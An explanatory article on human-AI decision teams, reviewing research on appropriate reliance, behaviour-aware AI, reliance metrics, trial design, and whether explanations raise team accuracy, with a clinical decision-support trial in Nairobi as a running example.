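# Designing AI that adapts to how people use its advice, and whether explanations help the team decide better

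## How people and AI systems decide together

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system gives a recommendation and a person makes the final choice. Doctors work this way with software that predicts which patients will return to hospital, judges with software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and loan officers with software that scores applicants. The quality of the decisions depends on the AI's accuracy, the person's skill, and when the person follows the advice. Researchers study whether explaining a recommendation helps people judge when to follow it, and whether developers can build AI systems around the way people respond to advice.

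At Penda Health, for example, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that works inside the clinics' electronic records. When an officer finishes filling in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes to a large language model, which returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red brings up a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on. In one visit, a red alert helped an officer notice an unnecessary antibiotic and take it off the prescription, though the officer could have closed the pop-up and kept the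 drug.

That visit contains every part of the setting: a case (the patient), the person's own judgement (the plan already in the notes), a recommendation, an explanation (the reason for the red flag) and a final decision. In symbols, a case *x* leads the person to a judgement *h(x)* and the AI to a recommendation *m(x)*. The final decision is *d = f(x, m(x), h(x))*, where *f* is whatever the person does with the advice. Developers know *m* because they built it, but they usually have to guess at *f*. A behaviour model is a mathematical model that predicts whether a person will follow a given piece of advice.

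*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in the same clinics that randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought the officer's choice unjustified in 716. At least 289 of those 716 must be cases where the officer followed part of the advice, so following advice is not always a yes-or-no matter. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues say that uneven use of the tool may have diluted its effect. Failures were also rarer than they had planned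 for, so a modest benefit remains possible.

### What counts as a good result

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the AI's advice. A team reaches complementarity when it is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Some papers, including *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), call this synergy.

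The second half of that definition is harder to meet. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier experiments in which advice with explanations helped people, but the team still did worse than the AI alone. In one of them, online workers tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled such experiments in a meta-analysis. Summarizing it, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that in decision tasks the combination often does worse than the better of the two alone.

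People can misuse AI advice by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). The rates of both need to be read together, because someone who accepts all advice never under-relies and someone who rejects all advice never over-relies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the standard definition of appropriate reliance, which is that people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

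Whether over-reliance or under-reliance does more damage depends on the setting. The Nairobi sample had 918 good alerts and 42 that the experts called unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so nearly all the possible errors were of under-reliance. Teams in a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), also erred more toward under-reliance. They missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from the AI, while it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Both rates were higher under certain patterns of advice. When two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, for example, teams gave up a correct first guess more than 10% of the time.

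### Kinds of explanation

In this literature, an explanation is anything shown with a recommendation to say why the AI made it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared several kinds of explanation in one task, where 288 participants approved or rejected loan applications.

- Feature weights are numbers or bars that show how far each attribute of the applicant pushed the AI towards approval or rejection. With text, the usual form is highlighting on the words that counted most.
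- Example-based explanations present similar past cases; Cau and Spano used the three nearest applicants, with the AI's prediction for each.
- Counterfactuals are altered versions of the case that would have changed the AI's answer, such as the same applicant with a higher income.
- Rules give an if-then condition under which the AI nearly always makes the same recommendation.
- Written rationales argue for the answer in ordinary sentences, as chatbots do by default.
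- Displayed confidence is a figure for how likely the AI is to be right on this case.

Displayed confidence is a borderline case of an explanation, since it shows the user how sure the AI is but not why. It is easy to display, though, so Bansal, Wu and colleagues used it as the simple baseline that a real explanation has to beat.

Feature weights are meant to describe how a model reached its output. A language model's written rationale instead gives reasons why its answer is correct, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these reasons need not reflect the process that produced the answer. A user who finds the reasons convincing has learned something about the argument but perhaps very little about the model.

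### Why the most accurate AI can make a worse team

The AI's accuracy affects the team's decisions only in cases where the person follows its advice, because the person decides the other cases using their own judgement.

Suppose a person faces 100 cases. On 60 of them the person has high self-confidence, meaning they feel sure of their own judgement before taking any advice, and they keep to that judgement whatever the AI recommends. On the other 40 they feel unsure and always follow the AI. The table shows how many decisions would be correct with each of two AI systems.

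| | 60 sure cases | 40 unsure cases | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| AI system A alone | 57 | 33 | 90 |
| AI system B alone | 48 | 37 | 85 |
| Person with A | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| Person with B | 54 | 37 | 91 |

System A alone gets five more cases right than System B, but a team using A gets four fewer right than a team using B. This is because A's advantage falls on cases where people don't follow its advice. The team using B reaches complementarity, meaning it decides better than either the person or the AI would alone. The team using A would do better to let the AI decide alone.

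Real people follow advice less reliably than the person in the table. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that an AI that keeps contradicting people where they feel sure will lose their trust, and that they may then ignore it on the unsure cases too. System B runs this risk because it makes 12 errors on the sure cases. Whether people follow the advice in some cases can therefore depend on how the AI behaves in others.

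Updating an AI to be more accurate can also make its users' decisions worse, if the new version makes errors they don't expect. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them. The researchers tested this with an online game in which workers either accepted an AI's answer about an object or obtained the right answer at a cost. Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Workers scored higher than they would have without the update if it only removed errors, but lower if it introduced new ones.

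### Two ways to improve the team

Designers can try to improve AI-assisted decisions either by helping people use the AI as it is or by changing the AI to suit them. *Accounting for Human Engagement Behavior to Enhance AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Yin, 2024) compares the two approaches, starting from the premise that people respond to AI advice largely through rules of thumb and biases and seldom weigh its strengths against their own.

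Early work on users' mental models fed into both lines of research. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied how people learn an AI's "error boundary", their name for the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. They used the same kind of game, with an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. The true labels were random, so the only thing a worker could learn was when Marvin failed. When Marvin erred on small circles, one worker first learned to distrust small red ones, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later worked out that colour didn't matter. Workers did better when Marvin's errors could be described by a short rule. A designer can therefore teach people where the AI fails or choose an AI whose failures are easy to learn.

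Explanations have been the most common way of helping the person, but developers have also tried training and changes to the interface. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used an algorithm to find groups of cases where people should rely on the AI more or less than they did, describe each group in plain language, and teach users these rules beforehand. The training raised team accuracy by 5.2% when the task was to detect traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect on multiple-choice questions. Penda Health changed the interface of its tool, AI Consult. Officers had to click a button to use the first version. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not follow correct advice. The second version runs automatically and interrupts only for a red alert. Penda had to tune the threshold for these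 alerts carefully, because in testing officers could start ignoring them when it was too low.

The other approach trains an AI to fit how people use advice, so it first needs a model of that behavior. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, compared the problem to doubles tennis, where the top-ranked singles player is not necessarily the best partner. They trained models to maximize the team's expected payoff, assuming a rational user who accepts a recommendation when the AI's stated confidence is high enough and otherwise solves the case alone. They also assumed the user is equally skilled on every case, which real users are not. A workshop paper, *Give Weight to Human Reactions*, proposed using people's self-confidence instead, since people take more advice when they doubt themselves. In 2024 Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware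 AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, developed this into a training method, reported higher team accuracy with real participants, and named the approach behavior-aware AI.

Behaviour-aware AI is AI that developers train or adjust with a behaviour model so that the team does well, whereas they train standard AI only to be as accurate as possible on its own. The person always makes the final decision, unlike in "learning to defer", where the system decides whether to settle a case or pass it to a human.

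Mahmood and colleagues argue that changing the AI may scale better than changing people, because models are easier to adjust. They acknowledge, however, that self-confidence is a poor guide to skill. An AI that concentrates on the cases where people feel unsure therefore does not address their confident mistakes. Only changing the person's mind can correct those, which is a good reason to keep working on explanations.

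### The dispute over explanations

The original hope was that explanations would expose the AI's errors. Users would distrust the advice and override it if the highlighted words had nothing to do with the question or the reasons did not make sense, and accept it if the reasons were sound. Explanations would therefore reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

The rival view is that an explanation mostly works as persuasion. Checking reasons takes effort and often knowledge that the user lacks, so people may judge an explanation by how fluent or expert it looks, and most wrong advice can look fluent. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, and Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in an experiment with 308 participants. The latter experiment also gave the first view some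 support, because participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, though only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so.

The two views can be hard to distinguish using overall scores. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants who saw only its overall advice followed it 67.8% of the time when it was right and overrode it 43.8% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations and separate advice for each type of input, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The share of trials in which people handled the advice correctly rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, although they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The share rose because they followed the AI more often, and its advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with an AI that was right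 only half the time, the share would have gone from 55.8% to 56.4%.

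## Setting the target and measuring reliance

Before building anything, a designer needs to plan how to measure accuracy on the same set of cases for the person alone, the AI alone, the team without explanations and the team with them. The designer can score the AI alone without participants, but the other three measurements need people, ideally assigned to conditions at random.

Doing better than the person alone is too weak a test, because people can pass it without knowing when to follow the advice. In the earlier experiment with fake hotel reviews, people did far better with the AI than alone, reaching 74.6% accuracy. But someone who followed the AI on a random two-thirds of the reviews and used their own judgement on the rest would have scored 75%. The comparison with the person alone still matters where law or policy requires a person to decide, because it shows whether the tool is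 worth having. Comparing the team with the AI alone then shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping the person in charge, which was 12 percentage points for the hotel reviews.

The AI's accuracy has to be measured on the cases used in the trial. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also used hotel reviews, with an AI that was 86% accurate in general. They picked equal numbers of reviews that it got right and wrong, so it was only 50% accurate on the reviews participants saw. Participants who saw explanations were 56.3% correct, which is well below the AI's general accuracy but above its accuracy on those reviews.

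### From following advice to team accuracy

In a task with two options, a person who gets advice can end up right in two ways: by following right advice or by overriding wrong advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write team accuracy as the sum of the two. Put in terms of how people respond to each kind of advice, this becomes:

*team accuracy = AI accuracy × share of right advice followed + (1 − AI accuracy) × error recovery*

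Error recovery is the share of wrong recommendations that the person replaces with the right answer. When there are only two options, every override of wrong advice is a recovery, but with more options a person can reject one wrong answer and pick another.

Suppose an AI is right on 70% of cases, and people follow 90% of its right advice and recover from 30% of its errors. Team accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%, two percentage points above the AI alone. Now suppose the designer adds an explanation that makes all the advice more convincing, so people follow 95% of the right advice but recover from only 15% of the errors. Team accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 71%, while agreement with the AI rises from 84% to 92%. A designer who tracked only agreement would count the explanation as a success.

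Whether the explanation helps also depends on the AI's accuracy. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right on 80% of cases, the explanation would raise team accuracy from 78% to 79%, both still below the accuracy of the AI alone.

To be more accurate than the AI alone, people have to correct more errors than they add by rejecting its right advice, and this gets harder as the AI improves. If they follow 90% of the right advice from a 70% accurate AI, they need to correct more than 23% of its errors. With a 90% accurate AI, they would need to correct more than 90%.

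Schoeffer and colleagues argue that neither accuracy nor reliance is enough by itself to judge an explanation. Accuracy can rise just because people follow more advice, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, and people who rely on the AI too much or too little may still do better than it would alone. In that experiment, adding explanations raised the share of trials that participants handled correctly by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. When the AI was wrong, however, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of overriding runs from 31% lower to 20% higher, so the experiment doesn't rule out that explanations made people much less likely to override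 wrong advice.

### Agreement, switching and relative reliance

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same behaviour. To compare them, suppose that the people in the example, working alone, are right on 75% of the cases the AI gets right and on 50% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is then 67.5%.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
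|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 72% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 84% | 92% |
| Switching to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 75% |
| Switching when the AI is right and the person was wrong | 60% | 80% |
| Keeping one's answer when the AI is wrong and the person was right | 60% | 30% |

Agreement is the easiest to measure, because that requires only the advice and the final decision. But people often agree with an AI because they had already reached the same answer. In the example, someone who never looked at the advice would still agree with it in about two-thirds of cases.

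Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people for a judgement before showing them the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the "switch fraction", which is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it differs from their first one. This excludes coincidental agreement but still counts good and bad switches together. In the table, the switch fraction rises from 51% to 75% while the team's performance gets worse.

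Schemmer and colleagues use two measures for cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, shown in the last two rows of the table. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the right answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people keep the right answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. The measures leave out cases where the two agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell which one the person relied on.

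Both measures connect to the formula for team accuracy. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI has confirmed, error recovery equals the person's initial accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong multiplied by relative self-reliance. Without the explanation, that is 50% × 60% = 30%. Even people who always kept their right answers when the AI disagreed could recover from only half of its errors, because their initial answers were wrong on the other half.

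In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people classify 16 hotel reviews each, first alone and then with the AI's advice. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was borderline statistically significant. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but not significantly. The researchers concluded that people had not simply become more willing to follow the AI, because that would have reduced self-reliance significantly. The data are too imprecise to establish this, since they are also consistent with a drop in self-reliance of about ten points.

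People in the group without highlighting kept most of their right answers because they rarely switched to the AI's answer at all. They switched in 29.6% of the cases where switching was right and 28.1% of those where it was wrong. Their high self-reliance therefore doesn't show that they could recognise wrong advice, although the researchers also interpreted it that way.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, reduces this comparison to a single number by dividing the first rate by the second. A value of 1 means that people switch just as readily to wrong advice as to right advice. The ratio is 1.05 for the group without highlighting and 1.27 for the group with it. For numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way towards the advice, the study uses the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided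 by the distance between that estimate and the advice.

An explanation can seem to help or harm depending on which side of relative reliance a study reports. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice (relative AI reliance) more often than those who saw only feature weights, but they kept their own right answers (relative self-reliance) less often than those who saw no explanation. Even so, plain accuracy is the most common measure in the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Sixteen report it, while ten report relative AI reliance and nine report relative self-reliance.

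### A benchmark for the best possible reliance

None of these measures shows how well people could have done. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 60 and the person on 40. Someone who follows the AI on a random 50 will, on average, get 30 of those right and 20 of the rest, for a total of 50. Someone who always follows the AI gets 60. Someone who follows it on 50 but chooses them perfectly gets 90. The switch fraction is 50% both for the person who gets 50 right and for the person who gets 90 right.

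Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, built a method around this distinction. They define a person's reliance level as how often the person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. In the example it is 60.
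- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of all the information available. If that information is enough to identify every AI error, it is 100.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. At a reliance level of 50%, it is 90.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is "reliance loss", the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score is "discrimination loss", the score lost by following it on the wrong cases. Someone who follows the AI on 50 cases chosen at random has a reliance loss of 10 points and a discrimination loss of 40. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, here 40 points, to put results from different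 experiments on the same scale.

Separating the losses helps a designer choose a remedy. Telling people how accurate the AI is might correct their overall reliance level, but someone who follows it on the wrong cases needs to learn where it fails. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the 2021 explanation experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found that discrimination loss made up most of the shortfall. They caution that the two losses are hard to treat separately because reducing one will probably affect the other.

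The benchmark depends on what people can see, and perfect choice may be impossible. If nothing visible distinguishes the AI's 60 right answers from its 40 wrong ones, the best anyone can do is follow it every time and score 60. The usual definition of over-reliance would still count 40 errors. If the cases are instead 50 sharp images and 50 blurred ones, and the AI is right on 40 of the sharp images and 20 of the blurred ones, the best policy is to follow it on the sharp images and keep one's own answer on the blurred ones. That scores 70, with 40 right answers from the AI and 30 from the person. No user could reach a target of 100 in either case.

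Estimating the benchmark from real data is difficult because almost every case is unique, so researchers can't directly count how often the AI is right on similar cases. Guo and colleagues instead calculate an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, they let the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcomes of the same cases it is deciding, which overstates how well it could do. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and test those choices on data they had set aside.

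Even a rough version of this exercise is worth doing before a trial, because it shows how much complementarity is possible. Guo and colleagues analysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgements, so no explanation could have produced much complementarity.

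The method treats the final decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates or advice that people follow in part, as the clinical officers in Nairobi often did. It also doesn't show whether people who followed the AI on the wrong cases had misjudged the AI or themselves.

### What an initial judgement changes

Relative reliance requires the person's own answer to each case, as does Guo and colleagues' benchmark. Twenty of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* therefore have a condition in which participants decide before they see the advice.

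Asking for that answer can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real decisions people don't make a separate judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues found signs of such an effect when they re-analysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice came closer to the best overall reliance level than those who saw it from the start, but were slightly worse at choosing which advice to follow. So an experiment that asks for a first judgement may mislead researchers about how people would rely on a product that doesn't ask for one.

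The trial should follow the order of events in the finished product. AI Consult checks a plan that the clinical officer has already written, so the work already includes an initial judgement. If the software instead shows a recommendation as soon as a case opens, the designer can leave out the initial judgement and use a separate group to measure how people do alone. Both terms of the accuracy formula can still be calculated, because they depend only on the advice, the final decision and the right answer. However, the designer can no longer tell whether the AI changed the person's mind on a given decision.

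### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Many experimenters also ask participants how much they trust the AI. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank's adviser but decides the advice is still the best option. People may also follow an AI they distrust because they are short of time, or ignore one they trust because they feel sure of their own answer.

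Self-reports give some information about how much people rely on AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.43. But the reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Self-reports can also stay almost the same when behaviour changes. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people with highlighting switched to correct advice more often than people without it, but average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without.

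Even a questionnaire that predicted reliance perfectly would not reveal whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. Questionnaires are better suited to things that decisions don't show, such as how tiring people found the task.

### Whether participants could have known better

Calling a decision over-reliance implies that the person could have decided better. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that many experiments don't give participants the information they would need to do so. They argue that participants need to know the possible outcomes, the choices open to them, how the researchers will score each choice, and enough about how the AI's advice relates to the truth to work out which choice is best. Of 46 experiments published between 2018 and 2021, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but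 only 10 of those 39 met these requirements in at least one condition.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and participants know it is right 80% of the time. They lose money whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. Participants who see explanations follow more of the wrong advice, and the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

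But nobody has told the participants how common delays are. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, its delay warnings are right 80% of the time. If only one flight in ten is delayed, out of 100 flights it will correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 18, so its warnings are right 31% of the time and people should book anyway. The AI also displays its confidence, but participants can't tell from the instructions whether that figure accounts for which outcome it predicted. The researchers could solve this by stating the probability that this particular prediction is right, or by first showing participants a sample of past flights with predictions and outcomes. Telling participants the outcomes during the task could also help, though people learn little from any single case.

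Payment can cause a similar mismatch. In 25 of the 39 experiments, researchers paid participants by one rule and judged their decisions by another. If one kind of error reduces pay more than another, a cautious choice may be best for the participant but still count as a mistake in the analysis.

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment is open to this objection too. They gave participants a general idea of the AI but no accuracy figure, so participants had little way of knowing that it would be wrong on half of the reviews.

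One reply is that real users often lack this information too, so experiments should reflect that. Hullman and colleagues answer that such an experiment also tests whether participants' prior beliefs happen to match the researchers' data, and that people don't bring their real-world goals into a laboratory task. They accept that a randomised trial can still show whether an explanation changed accuracy. That may be enough for a designer choosing between two versions of a product, provided that participants know about as much as future users will. But such a trial doesn't establish that people are biased, because they may have made sensible use of what they knew.

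### How many people to test

A trial also needs enough decisions to detect the difference that the designer cares about. Suppose the aim is to tell 70% accuracy from 75%, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

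Decisions by the same person aren't independent, since some people are better at the task or more inclined to follow advice. To correct for this, the designer multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 2,440 decisions, or 122 people, rather than the 63 needed if decisions were independent. With a correlation of 0.2, each group would need 300 people. At a correlation of 0.05, doubling the session to 40 decisions reduces the number of people per group only from 122 to about 93.

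The experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* had 309 participants on average. That is enough for two groups of 122, but not for the three needed to compare people working alone, human-AI teams without explanations, and human-AI teams with them.

Large changes in behaviour can accompany small differences in team accuracy. Detecting the fall in team accuracy from 72% to 71% in the earlier example would take about 3,100 people per group, at 20 decisions each. But the same explanation cut error recovery from 30% to 15%, which about 25 people per group would be enough to detect if each saw six wrong recommendations. Detecting a smaller fall in error recovery, from 40% to 35%, would take about 306 people per group, because only the AI's errors provide evidence.

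These calculations account for variation between people but not between cases. Schemmer and colleagues drew all their cases from a set of 32 reviews. If highlighting worked unusually well on those reviews, recruiting more participants would not have revealed it. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating the experiment beforehand with ideal participants, to check that the cases and the scoring allow a difference large enough to detect.

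In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) complains that experiments are often too small and that researchers rarely register their analysis plans in advance. Collins has read hundreds of these papers and says that fewer than 10% share their data openly, though this is an impression from reading rather than a systematic count. The lack of registered plans is more worrying because researchers can choose from several measures. A researcher who calculates agreement, switching, both kinds of relative reliance and accuracy has five chances to find a significant result. A designer can avoid this by naming team accuracy as the main outcome before the trial and committing to report the share of right advice followed and error recovery alongside it.

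## Checking whether explanations raise team accuracy

In early experiments on tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and predicting house prices, people who saw an AI's recommendations with explanations decided better than people working alone. But as with the fake hotel reviews described earlier, the AI alone did better than the team in every experiment that Bansal and colleagues listed. The table shows five of them.

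| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

### Why the early gains proved little

The improvements over the person alone were real, but people can achieve them just by accepting more advice from a much more accurate AI.

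Lai and Tan's experiment, in the first row, shows how this can happen. Some participants saw the AI's verdict on each hotel review with a random heat map, coloured shading that carried no information about how the AI had reached its verdict. According to the ranking in Guo and colleagues' re-analysis, these participants accepted more advice and did better than those who saw the verdict alone. Participants who saw a genuine heat map did better still, so the explanation's content may have helped. But telling people how accurate the AI was worked better than any of the explanations.

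People also had little to contribute because of the gap in skill, as the benchmark in the previous section showed. A better test needs cases where people and the AI can each catch some of the other's errors.

### A test with evenly matched people and AI

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two of the tasks, workers judged whether reviews were positive or negative, one using 50 beer reviews and the other 50 book reviews. The third used 20 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require logical reasoning but no legal knowledge. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

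Each participant did one task in one condition, with roughly 95 people per condition. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well:

- Single-answer explanations gave reasons for the recommended answer only. In the review tasks, these were highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI.
- Two-answer explanations also gave reasons for the AI's second choice, with highlights in another colour.
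- Adaptive explanations switched between these two formats depending on how confident the AI was.

In the review tasks, software generated the highlights, but one extra group saw adaptive explanations with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. No software of the time could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers took explanations of the right answers from a test-preparation book and shortened them to at most two sentences. They then wrote arguments for the wrong answers that matched these in length and tone.

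Participants saw the AI's advice before they answered and found out immediately afterwards whether they were right. In the review tasks, they earned 5 cents per correct answer and a bonus if they scored above 90%. The AI was 84% accurate, so always following its advice would not earn the bonus.

The AI's advice improved accuracy, but adding explanations produced no measurable further gain. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. Teams achieved this complementarity in the other two tasks as well. The table shows how much advice with displayed confidence improved on people's accuracy alone, and the p-value for each kind of explanation. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanation had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

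| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from advice with confidence | about 9% | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| Adding single-answer explanations | p = 0.24 | p = 0.22 | p = 0.64 |
| Adding adaptive explanations | p = 0.31 | p = 0.28 | p = 0.87 |

Two-answer explanations did not differ significantly from single-answer ones in any task. The hand-picked phrases did no better than the software's highlights, so poor highlighting is unlikely to be the whole problem.

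A non-significant result can mean that an experiment was too small to detect an effect, but the beer-review data are informative enough to make a useful benefit unlikely. Teams with single-answer explanations scored 88%, one point below those with confidence alone. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 2.6 percentage points to a gain of about 0.6. The LSAT result is weaker evidence because scores on 20 questions vary a lot by chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of three points.

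Participants liked the AI's help more than their results justified. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases called the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The gap was wider for book reviews and LSAT questions.

### Right advice and wrong advice

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, single-answer explanations made teams more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall scores did not show these opposite effects. Bansal and colleagues had already seen both in a pilot study with beer reviews and a simpler AI. One would expect this if explanations mainly persuade people to accept the AI's answer.

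The accuracy formula from the previous section shows why the two effects can cancel out. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8, so a rise of one percentage point in team accuracy when it was right offsets a fall of more than five points when it was wrong. On the LSAT questions, where the AI was right on 13 and wrong on 7, the same rise offsets a fall of less than two points.

When the AI was wrong about book reviews, however, teams with single-answer explanations were 5% more accurate than teams shown only the AI's confidence. Most participants working alone got these reviews right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less. Participants' own accounts fit this idea. In a sample of written answers about how they used the AI, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23%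 for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.

That two such similar tasks gave different results is also a reason for caution. Each result about wrong advice comes from only seven or eight AI errors. Hundreds of people responded to them, which gives a good estimate for those errors but not for errors in general. Another eight beer reviews might have produced a different result.

The written answers also give some idea of why explanations did so little to expose errors. Bansal and colleagues coded 409 answers, and 138 of them mentioned using the explanations. People said in 29 answers that the explanations helped them skim the text, and in only 17 that they used them to check the AI's reasoning. The question did not ask about checking, so more people may have done it. Still, someone who reads only the highlighted words of a review will tend to see the evidence for the AI's answer and miss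 the rest. One example review began with praise but ended negatively, so a reader who stopped at the highlighted first sentence would have misjudged it.

### Why adaptive explanations fell short

In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations for two answers led to less over-reliance than explanations for one, but people also gained less from correct advice. The researchers designed adaptive explanations to keep the benefits of both. When the AI's confidence was above its median, about 89% in both review tasks, participants saw reasons only for the AI's answer. When it was below the median, they also saw the case for the other answer. Each format therefore appeared for 25 of the 50 reviews.

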